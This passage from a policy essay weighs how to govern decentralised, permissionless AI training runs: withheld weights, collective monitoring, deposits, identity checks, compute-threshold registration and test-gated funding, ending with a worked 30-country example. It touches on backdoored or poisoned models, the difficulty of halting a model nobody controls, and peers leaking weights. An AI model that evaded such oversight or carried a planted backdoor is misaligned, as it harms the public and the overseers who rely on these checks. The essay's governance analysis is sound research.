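If nobody can extract the weights, users can't fine-tune away the safeguards on their own computers. They can use the model only through the network, which could screen their requests, correct faults and cut off users who cause harm. Long and colleagues want this control mainly so that the network can charge for access and pay the people who trained the model. This control would reduce misuse only if somebody used it for that purpose.

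It is not obvious who would screen requests and answers. A participant running a middle stage of the model sees only streams of numbers. Whoever runs the first and last stages is better placed to do the screening, but in a fully open network they could be strangers too.

Long and colleagues acknowledge that their method stops people from inspecting or disabling the weights, and could help someone run a harmful AI service without fear of a takedown. They suggest that a varied group of participants monitor the model together and publish continuous records of its behaviour. Outside researchers could still question the model as ordinary users, but they could not search its weights for a backdoor or, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, fine-tune it to find abilities it does not normally show. Being unable to fine-tune the model matters less while the weights stay secret, since attackers can't fine-tune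 it either, but it would matter a great deal after a leak.

For models as weak as those of 2026, preventing outside inspection seems to do more harm than releasing the weights. Secrecy prevents little misuse when criminals can download something better, while open weights let researchers study how a model trained by strangers turned out. The case for withholding the weights would be stronger for a model with dangerous abilities that existing open models lack. Even if the weights were withheld, somebody would have to examine the whole model before the public could use it.

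An organiser could arrange this by giving one trusted body, such as a government testing institute, a complete set of stages saved at the same point in training. Pluralis could do this with Pluralis-8B because it has all the stages. If nobody in a network has them all, the organiser would need to build in such an exception before training and accept that the tester's copy could also leak.

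## Choosing how far to restrict participation

A network that withholds the full weights from its participants is safer than one that sends everyone a copy, but it is also less open. Whether the added safety justifies this depends on the value of openness, which its supporters consider very high.

### The case for open participation

The main argument is about the concentration of power in AI. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, puts the full cost of training a new frontier model in the billions of dollars. Universities produced many of the field's breakthroughs but can hardly get access to the systems built on them. Daly (2026), in *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control*, cites Stanford University's finding that industry produced more than 90 per cent of notable models in 2025. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence*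 (2026) describes large technology companies using the market power they gained on the open internet to shut out rivals in AI.

Whoever builds the models also influences what people learn from them. Long gives the example of a student asking an AI tutor whether oligopolies are bad. If most schools used tutors built on the same few models, a few companies would shape the answer.

Relying on a few suppliers is also risky for countries. In *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (Eunews, 2026), the citizens' movement Eumans objects to AI developing on terms set "almost entirely by a handful of companies and two governments". In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny foreigners access to two models, and the company switched them off for everyone. A foreign hospital running an open model on its own machines would have been unaffected.

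Supporters also see openness as a safety measure. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, Naam (2026) calls concentrated power the greatest risk and argues that broad access is the best way to help defenders secure their systems. Open runs are also easier for outsiders to examine, because the organisers have to give strangers working instructions. For example, anyone can look up which collection of web pages Covenant-72B was trained on. Anthony Annunziata points out in AI Alliance's *The week AI sovereignty became an engineering discipline* that most open-weight models come without that information.

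The last argument is that decentralised training could make more data available. The same article cites an estimate that developers could run out of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032. Far more data is private, such as conversations, car sensor readings and security footage, and Kryś and colleagues note that its owners hesitate to hand it to AI companies. With decentralised training, each owner could train on its own machines and send out only model updates. Countries could then cooperate on a model without sending their data abroad.

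Some of these arguments, most clearly the one about private data, support decentralised training but not anonymous participation. Covenant-72B's validator detected copied work by testing each update on the text it had assigned, and it would not be able to do that with hospital records it was not allowed to access. The AI Alliance itself proposes a consortium, whose members would presumably know one another.

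The argument about power is also weaker in practice than in principle, because people who lend chips to a training run do not gain a say in it. Covenant AI and Pluralis chose the training text without giving contributors a vote. Both are companies, so a count like Stanford's would probably also count their models as industry models.

Models that anyone can download also provide independence, without a training network. Some are already better than Covenant-72B, so it adds little independence and little misuse risk. It would add more of both if other developers stopped releasing weights.

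### What already exists

Vance-Law and Bligen's *Alternatives to Concentrated AI* (Decentralization Research Center, October 2026) draws on 36 interviews with people who build or study such alternatives, three case studies by the builders, and nearly 30 working systems, institutions and standards. It finds that chip manufacturing and frontier-scale training remain concentrated, but that working alternatives exist everywhere else. It concludes that these alternatives can be useful without matching the frontier.

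The survey relies heavily on people who believe in the projects, so it is better evidence that the alternatives exist than that they work well. Still, it suggests that society could have many of the benefits of openness without very large open training runs. Vance-Law and Bligen also found that most of the alternatives fall outside the safety debate, which focuses on a few frontier systems. A rule that applied only to the largest runs would therefore not affect most of the alternatives.

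Clark imagines a similar division, in which networks train many of the models that run on people's devices and companies keep the largest models on their own servers.

### Long's argument that decentralisation lowers risk

Long goes further and argues that decentralised training would make even frontier AI safer on balance. Long has a financial interest in this conclusion as the head of Pluralis, which had raised $7.6 million by mid-2025 to build such networks. The argument rests on five premises.

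**Pooled computing can exceed what any company owns.** In Long's comparison of electricity use, Bitcoin's miners drew about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, about 70 times the 0.24 gigawatts that would power the 350,000 H100 chips Meta planned to own by the end of 2024. But AI chips cost far more per watt than mining machines, and Epoch AI estimates that the money invested in Bitcoin mining would buy only about one gigawatt of AI capacity. That is roughly four times what Meta planned, but large companies are already building sites of that size. Networks are still far behind. Covenant-72B used about a thousandth of Grok 4's computing, although Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026) describes independent contributors as training "frontier-scale models".

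Cooperation through open training networks would stop companies racing only if the networks produced better models than the companies did, which is unlikely while large companies have more efficient data centres and can copy the networks' methods. Until a network takes the lead, it is one more competitor. Slowing a race also requires parties that can make promises. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down, share safety standards and admit outside evaluators. The heads of several rival companies could respond, but a network with no operator would have nobody to sign an agreement to do this or make participants keep to it.

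**Ownership will be spread more widely.** Long proposes that participants receive shares in proportion to the computing power they contribute. A small country could then own part of a strong model without building a large data centre. Long concedes that those with more chips would have more influence, so a country that supplied 1 per cent of the computing power would have little say, though still more than it has as a customer. It would have this benefit even if the model were less capable than the most advanced ones.

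Public training data and methods give investigators a starting point, which the makers of closed models seldom provide. But they only describe what participants were supposed to do, so they don't show whether one of them planted a backdoor. Long therefore goes too far in writing that publishing both would remove the whole risk of poisoned models.

**Collective control can prevent malicious fine-tuning.** If nobody can extract the weights, anyone who wants to alter the model needs the other participants' agreement. Neither 2026 run worked this way, because at least one party in each had all the weights. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) lists two unsolved problems with collective decisions: how a blockchain could enforce decisions about training, and how to divide power among users, engineers, safety researchers, investors and affected communities. Under Long's scheme, the owners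 would profit when people used the model, so they might approve a lucrative change that harmed outsiders.

The premise that nobody can extract the weights also conflicts with much of the usual case for openness, because defenders could not adapt the model on their own machines and users would depend on the network. Supporters therefore cannot claim the benefits of both open weights and unextractable weights for the same network.

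Long does not estimate the size of any of these effects, so the claim that risk falls on balance is a judgement. A network would have to be at the frontier to reduce racing, and the no-off problem (nobody being able to halt the model) would also be most serious there. For networks as small as those of 2026, neither effect matters much.

### Comparing the options

A group that dislikes a restriction can copy the public software, remove the restriction and start another network. *A Technical Policy Blueprint for Trustworthy Decentralized AI* (2025) proposes writing rules that machines can read and enforce, such as giving someone access to a model only after they accept a legal agreement. Tamper-proof enforcement could stop members from breaking these rules inside the network, but not from leaving with the code. A restriction lasts longer if it applies to the chips, the money or the other participants,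 because a group that leaves cannot copy those.

| Option | Risk it reduces | Who enforces it | Cost to harmless participants | Could a copy drop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Leave networks open** | None | Nobody | None | There is no rule to drop |
| **Require deposits** | Cheating, cheap sabotage | The network's software | Money tied up, and lost if a machine fails | Yes, but cheats would benefit |
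| **Identify owners of large hardware** | Hidden or sanctioned participants | Sponsors, chip sellers, cloud companies | Paperwork and loss of anonymity | It could drop its own checks, but not the sellers' |
| **Register large runs** | Powerful models that nobody has examined | A government, through the sponsor | Little, apart from delay | Not legally, but an anonymous sponsor might ignore it |
| **Tie funding to safety tests** | Careless training and release | The funder | Delay, or less computing | Yes, if it found other money |
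| **Pay for defences** | Harm from any model | Governments and companies | None beyond taxes | No |

Leaving networks open is easiest to defend while their models add little to what people can already download. But a government may wait too long to restrict them, and no later rule can recall published weights. CFG wants developers to earn openness by demonstrating safety, and accepts that some future models may be too dangerous to release at any level of openness.

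Deposits discourage people from faking work, but someone who wants the weights for a criminal purpose can do the work honestly and get the deposit back.

The main question about identity checks is how much hardware should trigger them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would cover any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which it defines as a total processing performance of 253,184. Eight B200s, the hardware expected of each Covenant-72B peer, total 288,000, so the rule would have covered every peer that had them but not someone with a single gaming card. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of ways to verify such agreements, excludes consumer graphics cards and leaves open whether people could use them to break the rules. Rahman warns that a determined developer could also get around a size limit by using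 many clusters below it.

Regulators who register training runs don't have to count each participant's chips, but the compute threshold they choose matters just as much. According to Rahman, the draft treaty would monitor runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP and ban larger ones. Both permissionless runs of 2026 fall within the monitored range, but below the $10^{25}$ FLOP above which the EU presumes systemic risk. A regulator can also set a lower threshold for dangerous subjects. Until January 2025, an American executive order required developers to report runs above $10^{26}$ FLOP, or above $10^{23}$ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

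A funder can impose conditions without a new law. CFG wants research funders to support better release tests and ways for researchers to study models without downloading them. A public body that lends computing time could go further by providing it in instalments, each released only if the latest version of the model passes a test. The body's influence would depend on how much the project needed its help. Kryś and colleagues estimate that six leading start-ups in the field had raised about $145 million in venture capital by mid-2025, so companies like these could manage without public money, though a volunteer project might not.

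Defences are the only option in the table that helps whichever model an attacker uses. CFG recommends incident reports that countries can compare, training for the staff of essential services, and national teams that track AI-written attack code and attacks on critical infrastructure. Protect AI's Guardian, a tool already in use, scans models for tampering and security flaws and has found problems in thousands of models on Hugging Face. But such a scan would not show whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

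Defences also take time to build, and they are least reassuring when a single failure could be catastrophic. Naam would reconsider broad access if convinced that an AI model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction.

### A proposed run in 30 countries

Suppose a foundation offers to sponsor a permissionless run of $10^{25}$ FLOP, about 21 times the size of Covenant-72B, with participants in 30 countries. It plans to use the same design, with eight B200s per peer and a full copy of the weights for everyone. At the speed Covenant-72B's chips achieved, finishing in 180 days would take

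$$\frac{10^{25}}{(5 \times 10^{14}) \times (1.56 \times 10^{7} \text{ seconds})} \approx 1{,}300 \text{ chips},$$

or about 160 peers. Renting the chips at $3 an hour each would cost about $17 million. If Epoch AI's rough estimate of the loss from adding peers holds, the model would be only about as good as one trained on $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP in a data centre.

A cautious regulator and a defender of openness might choose as follows:

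| Measure | Cautious regulator | Defender of openness |
|---|---|---|
| **Open entry** | No | Yes, for anyone with suitable hardware |
| **Deposits** | Yes | Yes, if small and refundable |
| **Identity checks** | For all 160 peers, before they receive weights | No |
| **Registration of the run** | Yes, before training starts | Yes, as a public notice and not a permit |
| **Funding tied to tests** | Yes, with outside testers who can halt the run | Yes, if the pass mark is public in advance |
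| **Defences** | Yes, alongside restrictions | Yes, as the main protection |

The regulator and the defender could agree on registration because the sponsor has already given its name and the recipe would be public anyway. If the sponsor plans to offer the model in the EU, it has little choice. The run is so close to the systemic-risk threshold that a small error in the compute count could put it over, so the sponsor should prepare to notify the Commission. Both sides also gain from tests with published results, which give the regulator a warning and the defender evidence against exaggerated fears.

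The regulator and the defender disagree about identity checks. The regulator worries that a peer could leave halfway through with a copy of the model and finish the training privately for about $8 million. The defender would reply that checks exclude people who have good reason to hide their names from their own governments, and that a peer with a verified name can still leak the weights. The checks also lose most of their value once the sponsor publishes the model. Under the draft treaty's hardware limit, they would not work at all for a run on home computers, because each owner could fall below the limit, even though matching this run's speed would take more than 7,000 machines like those in Pluralis-8B.

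Changing the design could narrow the disagreement. If the sponsor split the model and kept the first and last stages, as Pluralis did, no contributor could leave with a working copy, and it would matter less who the contributors were. The regulator could then drop most identity checks, apart from those that sanctions law requires. The defender would have to accept that the sponsor alone would control the complete model until it passed the tests. This design is unproven at this scale, because the network would have to run about 70 times faster than Pluralis-8B's did.

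They would still have to agree on who judges the tests. The regulator would want a government institute to make the final decision on whether the sponsor may publish the weights. The defender would fear that a government could fail a model for political reasons, and would want several independent testers in different countries and a rule requiring the sponsor to publish the weights if most of the testers passed the model.
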